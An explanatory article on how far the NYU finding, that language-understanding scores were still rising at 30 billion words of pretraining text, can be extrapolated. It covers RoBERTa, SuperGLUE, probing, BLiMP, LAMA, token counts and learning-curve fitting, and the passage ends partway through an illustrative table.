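# Pretraining data and language understanding: how far learning curves can be extrapolated beyond 30 billion words

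## The forecast made at 30 billion words

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict words. Developers usually train one in two stages. In pretraining, they train the model to predict missing or upcoming words in general text, such as books, encyclopedia articles and news. In fine-tuning, they train it further on labelled examples of one task, such as answering yes-or-no questions. Pretraining takes far more text and computing than fine-tuning, so it matters how much each additional billion words improves the model's abilities.

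In November 2020 Yian Zhang, Alex Warstadt, Haau-Sing Li and Samuel Bowman of New York University released *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, a study of models pretrained on between 1 million and about 30 billion words. They reported that knowledge of grammar had nearly levelled off by 100 million words, but scores on five language-understanding tasks showed no significant sign of levelling off at 30 billion, except possibly on one task, CommitmentBank. They expected the understanding scores to keep rising if developers supplied 10 to 100 times more text.

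Zhang and colleagues made a stronger forecast in their published paper than in the preprint. In the 2020 preprint, they thought models were "likely to continue improving on these tasks" with more text. In the version published at a computational linguistics conference in August 2021, they wrote "likely to continue improving substantially". However, they weakened a related claim in the preprint's discussion section, that scores were probably still rising at "much larger data scales", by dropping the word "much". Between the two versions they changed the type of curve they fitted and added a test of factual knowledge, but they measured no model with more than 30 billion words of pretraining text. Any measurable improvement would bear out the 2020 forecast. The 2021 forecast requires a substantial improvement, but they didn't specify how many points that would be.

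### Encoders, generative models and understanding tasks

The model at the 30-billion-word end of the curves is RoBERTa-base, which Facebook AI released in 2019. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept the main pretraining task from an earlier model, BERT. The training program selects 15% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in a passage and replaces most of them with a blank. The model has to predict the original tokens from the text on both sides. Because the original passage contains the answers, nobody has to label the data, and almost any text can be used.

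Researchers call a model of this kind an encoder. A generative model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, predicts the next token from only the text so far. It can write whole passages by repeating that step, which an encoder is not built to do. Zhang and colleagues measured only encoders, but most of the models that developers have since trained on much more text are generative. Testing the forecast on those models therefore changes the type of model as well as the amount of text.

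The understanding tasks were the eight in SuperGLUE. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) assembled it because models had scored 88.4 on its predecessor, GLUE, above the human estimate of 87.1. They looked for tasks that were beyond the best systems of the day but that most college-educated English speakers could solve. Researchers call these natural language understanding (NLU) tasks and usually score them by accuracy.

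One of the tasks, COPA, tests reasoning about causes. The model receives the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and chooses whether the more likely cause is that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. Random guessing is right half the time. COPA has only 400 training examples, too few to teach a model much about sunlight and shadows during fine-tuning, so most of the knowledge it needs must come from pretraining. CommitmentBank, the possible exception in the forecast, is even smaller, with 250 training examples. Each example gives a short text and a claim taken from it, and the model judges whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

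### Learning curves, saturation and asymptotes

Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define a learning curve as a plot of performance on unseen data against the size of the training set. They distinguish it from a training curve, which tracks performance as a model makes repeated passes through the same data. Many researchers use "learning curve" for both, which often causes confusion. In the New York University work, the training set is the pretraining text, and performance is a model's score on unseen examples after fine-tuning.

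Viering and Loog recommend considering a logarithmic axis for such plots, because an ordinary axis can hide small but real gains. On a logarithmic axis, each equal step to the right multiplies the amount of data by the same factor. The span from 1 million to 30 billion words is about four and a half tenfold steps, and the forecast adds one or two more. This extends the line only modestly on the plot but requires at least 270 billion more words, and nearly 3 trillion at the upper end.

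Learning curves usually slow down as they rise. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, gives the most common form as

x(t) = x∞ + (x₀ − x∞) · e^(−γt)

where x₀ is the starting level, γ is the rate of learning and t is the amount of practice. The remaining quantity, x∞, is the asymptote: the value that the curve approaches but never passes. Suppose a score starts at 50%, the asymptote is 90% and each unit of practice halves the remaining gap. The score then goes to 70%, 80%, 85% and 87.5%, with each gain half the size of the one before.

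Saturation is a looser, practical idea. A score saturates when more data brings no measurable gain, so the saturation point depends on measurement noise as well as on the curve. In the example, if repeated runs differ by a point or two, the score saturates at about 88%, even though it keeps rising indefinitely under the formula.

"No sign of saturation at 30 billion words" describes only the part of the curve that the researchers measured. The asymptote could lie just above the last measured score or far above it. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so every one of these curves must flatten somewhere. But a flat stretch does not prove that learning is over. Novikov recalls an 1899 study in which people learning telegraphic code stopped improving for a time while they moved from recognising letters to recognising words, and then from words to phrases.

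### Words, tokens and repeated text

The horizontal axis of these curves is in words, while most later work counts tokens. The two differ because a model's vocabulary is limited (RoBERTa's has about 50,000 entries) and its software splits rarer words into pieces. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that one token of English is about three-quarters of a word, or four characters. The ratio varies with the vocabulary and the kind of text.

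The 30 billion is itself an estimate. In an earlier paper from the same group, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, derived it from the size of RoBERTa's training text, 160 gigabytes. Dividing 30 billion words by three-quarters gives 40 billion tokens. Dividing 160 gigabytes by four characters per token, at one byte per character, gives 40 billion as well. The forecast then covers the following range:

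| Amount of text | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, last measured point | 30 billion | about 40 billion |
| 10 times more | 300 billion | about 0.4 trillion |
| 100 times more | 3 trillion | about 4 trillion |

Confusing the amount of unique text with the number of tokens seen can distort comparisons far more than the choice between words and tokens. The amount of unique text is the size of a corpus with repeated text counted only once. The number of tokens seen includes everything the model processes in training, including repeats. Developers often train a model on the same corpus many times, and each complete run through it is called a pass, or epoch.

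The two counts differ widely for RoBERTa's longest training run. Liu and colleagues trained the larger version of the model for 500,000 steps, with about 8,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens in each step. That is roughly 2 trillion tokens seen, or about 50 passes through 40 billion tokens of unique text. The run is already within the forecast's range of 0.4 to 4 trillion if we count tokens seen, but it is still at the 40-billion-token starting point if we count unique text, as Zhang and colleagues did in their plot.

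The amount of unique text and the length of training both affect scores. Liu and colleagues first increased the text from 16 to 160 gigabytes while holding the number of steps at 100,000. Accuracy on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 89.0% to 89.3%. They then trained five times longer on the same 160 gigabytes, and accuracy rose to 90.2%, a larger gain than the one from ten times as much unique text.

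In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) varied only the amount of unique text used to train T5, a Google model. Every model processed 34 billion tokens, but they cut the unique text to between about 8 million and 540 million tokens and repeated it to make up the difference. Scores fell as the unique text shrank, though the drop was limited when the text was repeated only 64 times.

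Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that this fits poorly with their own curves, on which the understanding tasks gain most beyond a billion words. In the preprint they suggested that the number of unique tokens might matter less than the number of training iterations, "within reasonable limits". The published version replaces this suggestion with a list of differences between the two experiments. In the same passage, the preprint gives the T5 corpus sizes in words rather than tokens, which overstates them by about a third. The published version changes most of these to tokens but still has one "34B words".

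### From more text to higher scores

Zhang and colleagues plotted task scores directly against the number of words of pretraining text. Their curves leave out an intermediate quantity, the model's prediction loss, which is what pretraining reduces. The loss for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The pretraining loss is the average over text held back from training, measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30 nats.

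With the loss included, the forecast depends on three claims:

- More text lowers the loss.
- A lower loss raises task scores.
- The curve relating text to scores keeps its shape beyond 30 billion words.

Each link can fail while the others hold. The link from text to loss has the best support. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, treat it as established that loss improves reliably as developers increase model size, computation and data. But the forecast concerns data alone, and extra text may lower loss only slightly if the model is too small to absorb it or if the text mostly repeats the existing corpus. Loss can also fall without new text. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the same books and Wikipedia articles for the same number of passes, changing only how many sequences it processed per step and how large its adjustments were. Their results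 imply a loss of 1.38 nats in one setting and 1.30 in another.

The link from loss to task scores is weaker. Another setting of that experiment had a better loss, 1.33 nats compared with 1.38, but its accuracy on MNLI was 84.6% compared with 84.7%. That difference in accuracy is too small to mean anything by itself, but it shows that a real improvement in loss need not raise the score on a particular task. Lourie and colleagues found smooth, predictable improvement with falling loss on only 18 of 46 tasks, or 39%.

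Viering and Loog reviewed decades of work on learning curves and found no universal form. Performance sometimes even gets worse with more data. Lourie and colleagues describe structural breaks, where the formula that fits one part of a curve does not apply to the rest, so even careful experiments with small models cannot predict how large ones will perform. If the cause of the gains were known, one could ask whether it was likely to persist. Zhang and colleagues did not know the cause. They suspected that factual knowledge played a large part, but their curve for factual knowledge showed signs of slowing between 1 and 30 billion words and the SuperGLUE curve did not. The cause cannot be inferred from the shape of the curve either, since, as Novikov argues, quite different mechanisms produce curves that look the same.

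The 2020 wording of the forecast is correct if more text lowers the loss and a lower loss raises scores. The 2021 wording includes "substantially", so it also depends on the shape of the curve beyond the data, and the claim about that shape has the least evidence behind it.

### Why the forecast mattered

Zhang and colleagues ask in their introduction which skills researchers should expect to improve once pretraining goes past 30 billion words. Collecting more text was a dependable way to get better models if understanding was still rising steeply. If it was about to level off, research money was better spent on improving training methods. Warstadt and colleagues had faced this choice in their earlier paper, where they wrote that their results led naturally to ever more pretraining, with GPT-3 as the example, but declined to call that the only or the best way forward.

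A comparison with people made the need for better methods more pressing. The group estimated that people learn language from around 10 to 100 million words. RoBERTa-base had 300 to 3,000 times as much text, and the forecast covered a further increase of 10 to 100 times.

The published version also has a section on ethics, which the preprint lacks. In it the authors warn that by projecting substantial gains from more data, their work "could legitimize and encourage the trend of ever growing datasets". They note that training very large models damages the environment, that the expense shuts out scientists with fewer resources, and that models reproduce the social biases in their training text. They hope that their results for small models will counter the trend, since a model pretrained on 100 million words already handles most of the grammar they tested, and a corpus of that size is small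 enough to curate carefully.

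## What was measured from 1 million to 30 billion words

Zhang and colleagues based their forecast on sixteen models and five kinds of test. Three mainly cover grammar and sentence structure, one covers facts, and the last is fine-tuning on SuperGLUE tasks. For each, they plotted the models' scores against the amount of pretraining text.

### The models

Twelve of the sixteen models are the MiniBERTas, which Warstadt and colleagues had trained for their earlier paper. They kept RoBERTa's design and fill-in-the-blank task but trained each model on far less text: 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words. About three quarters of the text came from English Wikipedia and the rest from Smashwords, a site for self-published e-books.

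The best model size, number of training steps and other settings vary with the amount of text, so Warstadt and colleagues trained 25 models with randomly chosen settings at each of 1 million, 10 million and 100 million words. They trained 10 at 1 billion words, where each run takes more computation. At every amount they kept the three models of the same size with the lowest perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about a missing token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. The best model had a perplexity of 134 at 1 million words, 10.8 at 10 million, 4.6 at 100 million and 3.8 at 1 billion. The selected 1-million-word models have 45 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the other selected models have 125 million, the same as RoBERTa-base.

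The thirteenth model is RoBERTa-base itself, which Facebook AI trained for longer and on more varied text. The last three are untrained models with RoBERTa-base's design and random parameters, so their scores are the starting level for most of the curves.

The plots have three trained models at each of the four smaller amounts of text but only one at 30 billion words, and none between 1 billion and 30 billion. Models trained on the same amount of text can differ noticeably. On one grammar test, the three 100-million-word models scored 76.3%, 79.1% and 79.7%. The spread at 30 billion words can't be estimated from a single model, although the claim that scores were still rising depends more on that model than on any other.

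### Reading grammar out of frozen models

In classifier probing, researchers freeze a pretrained model's parameters and train a small separate program, called a probe, to extract information from the model. The frozen model turns each token in a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. The probe receives only the vectors for one or two marked phrases and decides whether a given label is correct.

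Zhang and colleagues used ten probing tasks from *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019). For example, in the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", one task is to label "brand" as a noun, and another is to label "Disney" as an organisation. A third is to classify whether "Disney" and "it" refer to the same thing. The probe receives only the vectors for the marked words, so it can use the rest of the sentence only if the frozen model has encoded that context in those vectors.

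A probe can also learn part of a task by itself. For example, it may learn that certain words are usually nouns, whichever model supplies the vectors. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested probes on random vectors from untrained models and credited only the improvement above that baseline to pretraining.

By this measure, models learn grammar early. Zhang and colleagues estimated that models made 90% of the attainable improvement across the ten tasks with less than 20 million words. They defined the attainable level as the point where their fitted curve flattens, so the percentage depends on the fit as well as on the scores. Syntax tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and phrases, took about 10 million words to reach 90% of the improvement. Scores on tasks closer to meaning, such as working out who did what to whom, rose a little later and were still improving slightly after 100 million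 words.

The Winograd task is the main exception. The probe classifies whether "they" in a sentence such as "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy" refers to the characters or the audiences. Grammar allows both readings, so the answer depends on knowing why people entertain one another. Scores on this task rose significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. This result is tentative because the dataset is smaller than the others, the scores are noisier, and results on Winograd tasks depend heavily on how researchers set up the question.

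### Measuring how hard the probe has to work

A probe can reach the same accuracy on two models even when the labels are much harder to extract from one model's vectors. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes this difficulty. They imagine a sender who knows the correct labels and a receiver who has only the model's vectors. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels, so lower is better.

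In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The sender and receiver have no trained probe for the first block, so they treat all labels as equally likely. They then both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. The total length is

L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of examples in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on blocks 1 to i gives to the correct labels in the next block. With two possible labels, an uninformed guess costs one bit. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 99% brings the cost down to about 0.015 bits. If the vectors present a feature clearly, the probe learns it from the first few blocks and the rest cost almost nothing. If the feature is hard to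 extract, the probe needs more examples and the total is larger.

Voita and Titov demonstrated the difference with ELMo, an older language model. They trained one probe to predict real parts of speech and another to predict tags they had assigned to words at random. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe for random tags was more accurate (96.3% versus 93.7%). But the random tags took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones took 173,000, because the probe had to memorise each word's random tag.

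Zhang and colleagues found no substantial difference between the curves for this measure and for probe accuracy, though they had expected this measure to improve later. A delay might have suggested that a model first stores grammatical information and needs much more text to make it easy to use, which would help explain why the understanding scores rose so late. Most of the reduction in bits came with fewer than 100 million words. On the Winograd task, the probes probably failed to learn at all, and no curve fitted the results well.

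This is weaker evidence against the idea than it looks. In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues split the total into the bits needed when the receiver already has the fully trained probe and the extra bits that account for describing the probe itself. On most tasks, the first part varied much more between models, so the total mostly tracked how well the probe performed, as accuracy does. They also kept the models frozen, whereas developers usually fine-tune the whole model for a real task. Both versions of the paper leave open the possibility that grammatical information becomes easier to use with more text.

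### Choosing the grammatical sentence

The third test uses *BLiMP* (2019) and needs no probe. Alex Warstadt and six co-authors built *BLiMP* from pairs of almost identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 12 categories of grammar. To score a sentence with an encoder, the researchers mask one token at a time, record the log probability that the model gives to the original token, and add these up. The model is right if the grammatical sentence gets the higher total, so guessing scores 50%.

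Zhang and colleagues list every model's accuracy in an appendix. The table below averages the results of the three models at each of the four smaller amounts of pretraining data.

| Pretraining words | All pairs | Determiner–noun agreement | Island effects | Quantifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 58.6% | 60.6% | 49.3% | 65.8% |
| 10 million | 72.0% | 90.7% | 50.6% | 61.3% |
| 100 million | 78.4% | 94.4% | 62.0% | 62.4% |
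| 1 billion | 81.8% | 95.7% | 66.5% | 67.0% |
| 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | 85.4% | 97.0% | 80.7% | 69.8% |
| Individual people | 88.6% | 92.2% | 84.9% | 86.6% |

Zhang and colleagues write that models trained on 100 million words score within 9 points of people and gain only 6 more points with additional text. Both figures use the best of the three models trained on 100 million words, which scored 79.7%. If the average of the three is used instead, the gap is 10 points and the later gain is 7.

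The human score is also a low standard. It measures how often one person agrees with the intended answer, and people sometimes make mistakes or rush. When the collection's creators took the majority vote of 20 people, agreement rose to 96.4%. RoBERTa-base scores 3 points below an individual but 11 points below the majority vote, so it has more room to improve than the usual comparison with an individual suggests.

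The overall score kept rising, but more slowly. The first tenfold increase in text added 13 points, the second added 6 and the third added 3. The thirtyfold increase from 1 billion to 30 billion words added almost 4, or about 2.5 points per tenfold increase.

Results differ widely across the three categories in the table. Accuracy on determiner–noun agreement, which rules out phrases such as "that chairs", reached 91% with only 10 million words. Determiners and nouns appear together in most sentences, and the two words that have to match are close together.

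Island effects involve a less common kind of sentence, in which the words that matter are often far apart. English speakers can ask "Which bikes is John fixing?" but not "Which is John fixing bikes?", because "which" cannot move to the front without its noun. Accuracy on island effects rose by about 13 points between 1 million and 100 million words and by almost 19 points afterwards, mostly between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Accuracy on a related category, filler–gap dependencies, rose by 15 points and then by a further 14. These figures come from the appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper, and they contradict its statement that 90% of the possible improvement in both categories came between 1 million and 100 million words. The conclusion that models have learned grammar by 100 million words therefore holds on average, but not for every rule.

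Quantifiers are a different kind of exception. One pair contrasts "Nobody ate more than two cookies", which is acceptable, with "Nobody ate at least two cookies", which is not. Accuracy on quantifiers rose by only 4 points as the amount of text grew 30,000-fold, and RoBERTa-base still scored 17 points below individual people. The curve is almost flat because the models have barely learned the distinction, so a flat curve need not mean that a model has nothing left to learn.

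### Filling in facts

For factual knowledge, Zhang and colleagues used LAMA, a set of more than 50,000 statements with one word missing. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built it from four sources:

- Google-RE supplies birth dates, birthplaces and places of death from Wikipedia.
- T-REx supplies up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations in Wikidata, a public database.
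- ConceptNet supplies everyday knowledge, such as what people use to bathe a dog.
- SQuAD supplies 305 reading-comprehension questions, which the researchers rewrote by hand as statements, such as "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

The model fills each blank as it did in pretraining, with no further training on the task. An answer counts as correct only if the model gives the right word a higher probability than every other word in the vocabulary, and the score is the proportion of blanks filled correctly. Petroni and colleagues call the score a lower bound on the model's knowledge, because they wrote one template for each relation and a model that fails with one wording sometimes succeeds with another.

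Models learned facts much later than most grammar. Most of the LAMA curves rose fastest after 100 million words, when the grammar curves were already levelling off. On ConceptNet, the proportion of correct answers rose by more than 5 percentage points between 1 billion and 30 billion words, a large change on a test where even the best models answered fewer than one question in five correctly.

In the results from Zhang and colleagues, the overall curve for factual knowledge starts to rise more slowly, but some of the curves for individual LAMA tasks keep rising. They write that many of these tasks show no clear sign of saturation and that much more text would probably help.

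### Fine-tuning on understanding tasks

The last test is fine-tuning on five of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose the five on which they expected scores to vary significantly at these amounts of text. That was a sensible way to get informative curves, but it makes the results less representative of language understanding tasks in general.

CommitmentBank and COPA are two of the five. Wang and colleagues give examples of the other three:

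- In BoolQ, the model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question that somebody typed into Google. One passage says that the Coca-Cola Company bottles Barq's root beer, and the question is whether Barq's is a Pepsi product.
- In WiC, the model sees a word in two contexts, such as "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows", and decides whether it has the same meaning in both.
- In RTE, the model decides whether a short text implies a given statement. A report that the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve has died of lung cancer does not imply that Reeve had an accident.

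The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on each task, trying several learning rates and batch sizes. Fine-tuning can change the whole model, whereas the probing tests kept it frozen. The score therefore reflects both what the model learned in pretraining and how well it learns a new task from a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples.

On most of the five tasks, the fitted curve rose fastest above 1 billion words. CommitmentBank is the only task that may have levelled off by 30 billion, but a change in slope is also hardest to judge there because the task has so few examples. A single answer moves accuracy by 1.8 points on the 57-example development set and by 0.4 points on the 250-example test set.

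The kind of knowledge tested seems to affect when a learning curve rises at least as much as the method of measurement does. Two comparisons keep the method roughly the same but change what the model has to know. The Winograd task uses the same kind of probe as the early-rising grammar tasks, but its curve rose late. LAMA and BLiMP both use the model's own predictions without further training, yet LAMA rose much later. The use of fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the SuperGLUE curves rise late.

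### The same order within a single training run

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, found a similar order in *Probing Across Time*. They repeated the pretraining of RoBERTa-base, which a separate team had developed, saved about 62 copies of the model along the way and tested each one. They plotted the results against the number of training steps rather than the size of the corpus.

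Scores on probes for linguistic structure made 97% of their improvement within the first 20% of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model needed more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score. Many reasoning skills never developed; for instance, the model did no better than guessing when asked which of two objects is usually larger. Fine-tuned scores also improved at different rates. The model took about a third of training to reach 97% of its best score at judging whether a film review is positive, but took longer to reach that level on a Winograd task than on any of the probes.

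The two studies agree on the order of learning but not on the amounts of data. A fifth of the Washington training run is about 25 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times the 20 million words at which Zhang and colleagues found most of the improvement in grammar. The MiniBERTas processed their small corpora many times, whereas the Washington model went through its 46 billion tokens fewer than three times. A small corpus can therefore be enough to teach grammar even if a short training run is not.

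The Washington group also varied the corpus. Increasing the Wikipedia text from 4 to 12 gigabytes made no substantial difference to scores on any group of probes, even those that test facts from Wikipedia. A 36-gigabyte mixture of Wikipedia, news and stories improved scores on every group. The researchers concluded that variety may matter more than quantity. The rise in the New York University curves between 1 billion and 30 billion words may therefore partly reflect variety, because the training text changes over that range from Wikipedia and books to a much broader collection.

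### Rare facts as an explanation

In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues suggested that common sense might play a large part in the late rise in SuperGLUE scores. People learn much of it from seeing and handling things rather than from language, so a model trained only on text should need far more text than a person does. In the published version, they suggested the same of factual knowledge, citing the new LAMA results.

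The explanation is plausible because some facts appear in text far more often than others. If a fact appears once in every billion words, a corpus of 100 million words will probably not contain it, one of 1 billion words will contain it about once, and one of 30 billion words will contain it about 30 times. Models can therefore learn rarer facts as the corpus grows, whereas even a small corpus is enough for them to learn rules of grammar that appear in almost every sentence.

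In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly a model's knowledge depends on such repetition. They took questions from trivia collections, such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", and used software to count the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, in this case Dante and Florence. They asked generative models the questions and compared accuracy with the counts. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

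The document counts are rough. When the researchers checked a sample of 300 documents by hand, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. Questions about obscure things might also be harder in themselves, so the researchers looked at the answers of people who could read the relevant text. These people did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so obscurity was a problem for the models because they had to answer from memory.

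They also tested the effect directly by training two models with 4.8 billion parameters. For the second, they selected 100 questions at each level of frequency and deleted every relevant document, which removed about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so the deletion made little difference there. The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, which would have lowered its scores slightly but would not explain why the loss was concentrated in the questions with the most deleted documents.

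These results imply further steady, but not dramatic, gains from more text. BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 points across three tenfold increases in relevant documents, an average of about 10 points for each. If ten times more text contained ten times more documents about every fact, accuracy might rise by a similar amount. Kandpal and colleagues were less optimistic, writing that moderate increases, such as five times more text, usually bring small gains in accuracy. They also doubted that adding new sources would help much, because separate corpora cover the same facts to similar degrees. The rank correlations between document counts in the five corpora they compared were between 0.87 and 0.97.

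Accuracy also depends on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was more than four times as accurate as one with 560 million parameters. An encoder the size of RoBERTa-base, which has only 125 million parameters, may be too small to store many of the additional facts in a corpus 100 times larger, even if it is trained on each of them repeatedly.

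Rare facts also explain the gains on some SuperGLUE tasks better than on others. In COPA the model must rely almost entirely on its own knowledge, but BoolQ and RTE provide a text that contains most of the relevant information. When Kandpal and colleagues gave their models a paragraph containing the answer, the models no longer did worse on obscure facts. Yet BoolQ and RTE scores showed no more sign of levelling off than COPA scores did. Background knowledge can still help a model to read a passage. The Barq's passage never mentions Pepsi, so the model has to know that Coca-Cola and Pepsi are different companies. But that fact is not rare, and the overall LAMA curve slowed while the SuperGLUE curve did not, so something besides factual recall probably contributed.

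### Learning which features to use

Another possibility is that models recognise grammar early but do not rely on it until much later. More than one rule usually fits a fine-tuning dataset. If most of the true statements in a dataset are short, a model can score well in training by using length instead of meaning, but it will fail on examples where length does not predict truth.

In their earlier experiment, Warstadt and colleagues tested which kind of rule a model prefers. They chose four grammatical features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains the word "the". They first fine-tuned each model on one feature at a time to check that it could recognise the feature. Most models did so almost perfectly, although those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the grammatical features.

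Next, they paired every grammatical feature with every surface feature, which gave 20 tasks, and fine-tuned the models on examples in which the two features always occurred together. In a simplified version of one task, "The cats who eat mice are purring" has the label 1, and "Some cats who are eating mice purr" has the label 0. A model could learn that 1 means a main verb in "-ing" or that 1 means the word "the", since both rules fit all the training examples. The researchers then tested the model on sentences that separate the two rules, such as "Some cats who eat mice are purring", which is 1 under the grammatical rule and 0 under the surface rule. They summarised the answers as a correlation that runs from 1, if the model always follows the grammatical feature, to −1, if it always follows the surface feature.

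All the MiniBERTas, including those trained on 1 billion words, mostly followed the surface features. Only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent preference for grammar, though it still used the surface rule much of the time. On tasks where the surface feature was the word "the", it was the only model that usually relied on a more abstract property of the sentence instead, even though "the" was a perfect clue.

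The researchers also measured how easily they could change a model's preference. They replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with sentences that fit only the grammatical rule. The 1-billion-word models switched to the grammatical rule when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the examples were replaced. The 10-million-word and 100-million-word models needed between 0.3% and 1%, and the 1-million-word models never switched completely. The preference for the grammatical rule therefore grew stronger with more pretraining text, even among models that started out favouring the surface rule.

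This could explain why SuperGLUE scores rise late, particularly on tasks with few training examples, where misleading clues are harder to rule out. The change also falls between 1 billion and 30 billion words, where the SuperGLUE curves were still climbing. However, the experiment used artificial sentences and few features. Warstadt and colleagues also dropped some features because their models could not recognise them. One was whether a sentence contains a pair of opposites, such as "little" and "big", which only RoBERTa-base could detect. The finding that models recognise features early therefore applies only to the features that remained, and models need billions of words even to recognise some aspects of meaning.

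If feature preference is the main cause, there was still room for improvement at 30 billion words. Warstadt and colleagues thought that RoBERTa-base was partway through the change, so more text could make its preference more consistent. This improvement would stop once a model reliably chose the right features. Better fine-tuning data might also replace some of the additional pretraining. In one task, 10 helpful examples among 10,000 were enough to make RoBERTa-base follow the grammatical rule.

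Learning rare facts would produce a different curve, because there are always rarer facts to learn. Scores could keep rising slowly for as long as the model had room to store these facts and the tasks tested them. Zhang and colleagues did not choose between the two explanations. Both are consistent with rising scores up to 30 billion words, but they imply different amounts of improvement over the next hundredfold increase in data.

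## How fitting a learning curve determines its projection

The forecast depends partly on the curves that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their scores. They used a different formula in each version of the paper, on nearly the same data. Both formulas give curves that eventually level off, and the height of that plateau determines how much improvement is left. For the understanding tasks, their data provide very little information about that height.

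### The two formulas

In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, after taking the logarithm of the number of words. If x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of words, the general form is

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

The floor is the score with little or no pretraining text, and the ceiling is the asymptote. The curve is steepest at x = m, where the score is halfway between the two, and k sets how steep it is there. They chose this curve because it fitted their results well, and noted that an exponential curve might also be reasonable.

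For the published version Zhang and colleagues switched to an exponential curve with four parameters:

E(Pₙ) = P∞ − (P∞ − P₀) · e^(−α · n^β)

Here E(Pₙ) is the expected score after n words, P₀ is the starting score and P∞ is the asymptote. On a logarithmic axis, β sets how gradual the rise is, and α sets where the rise occurs for a given β. The formula comes from psychology, where n counts a person's practice trials. Zhang and colleagues treat each word of pretraining text as one trial.

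If β is 1, the curve is an ordinary exponential and completes the middle 80% of its rise over a 22-fold increase in data. That is too abrupt for scores that keep climbing as the data grow by several orders of magnitude. With β at 0.45, the same part of the rise takes a 950-fold increase.

The two formulas can look alike on a plot and still project different gains. A logistic curve reaches half of its total gain at its steepest point. The exponential curve is steepest on a logarithmic axis where α · n^β equals 1, and by then it has reached 63% of its total gain. If a score has risen 10 points by its steepest point, the logistic curve projects 10 more points and the exponential curve projects fewer than 6.

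The logistic and exponential curves also approach the asymptote at different speeds. Near the top of a logistic curve, each tenfold increase in text shrinks the remaining gap by about the same factor, so the gap follows a power law in the number of words. Under the exponential curve, the gap shrinks by a larger factor each time. Novikov links exponential curves to learning in which each step removes a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty, and power laws to working through a long tail of rare situations. If understanding scores rise because models learn ever rarer facts, the logistic curve's slower approach seems more natural. But Novikov also shows that exponential curves with a suitable spread of rates combine into a power law, so finding a power law would not confirm that explanation.

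Both formulas include an asymptote, so "no sign of saturation at 30 billion words" can only mean that the curve is still well below its fitted asymptote at that point. Many plots in the published version set the fitted asymptote to 1, so the plotted heights of the measured scores also depend on the fit.

The result for grammar depends much less on the formula, and both versions give the same 20-million-word estimate for the probing tasks. Those curves, unlike most of the SuperGLUE curves, flatten within the measured range, so the scores there show roughly where the asymptote is.

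### How little the data fix the asymptote

The published formula has four unknowns, and Zhang and colleagues trained models on five amounts of text. The untrained models help to fix P₀. For a score that rises late, the models trained on 1 million and 10 million words add little information about the asymptote because they score close to the starting level. Most of it has to come from the models trained on 1 billion and 30 billion words, and there is a thirtyfold gap between those amounts.

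RoBERTa-base is the only model at 30 billion words, while the other sizes have three models each, so the researchers counted its results three times in the fit to give every size equal weight. The copies add no information, but they pull the curve towards that model's score, even if that score is unusually high or low by chance.

An invented example shows how much freedom this leaves. Curves A and B use the logistic formula with a floor of 54. Curve A has a ceiling of 80, k = 1.3 and m = 9.3. Curve B has a ceiling of 95, k = 0.9 and m = 10.38. Curve C uses the published exponential formula, with P₀ = 54, P∞ = 77, β = 0.45 and α = 0.0000504.

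| Words of text | Curve A | Curve B | Curve C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 54.4 | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| 10 million | 55.2 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
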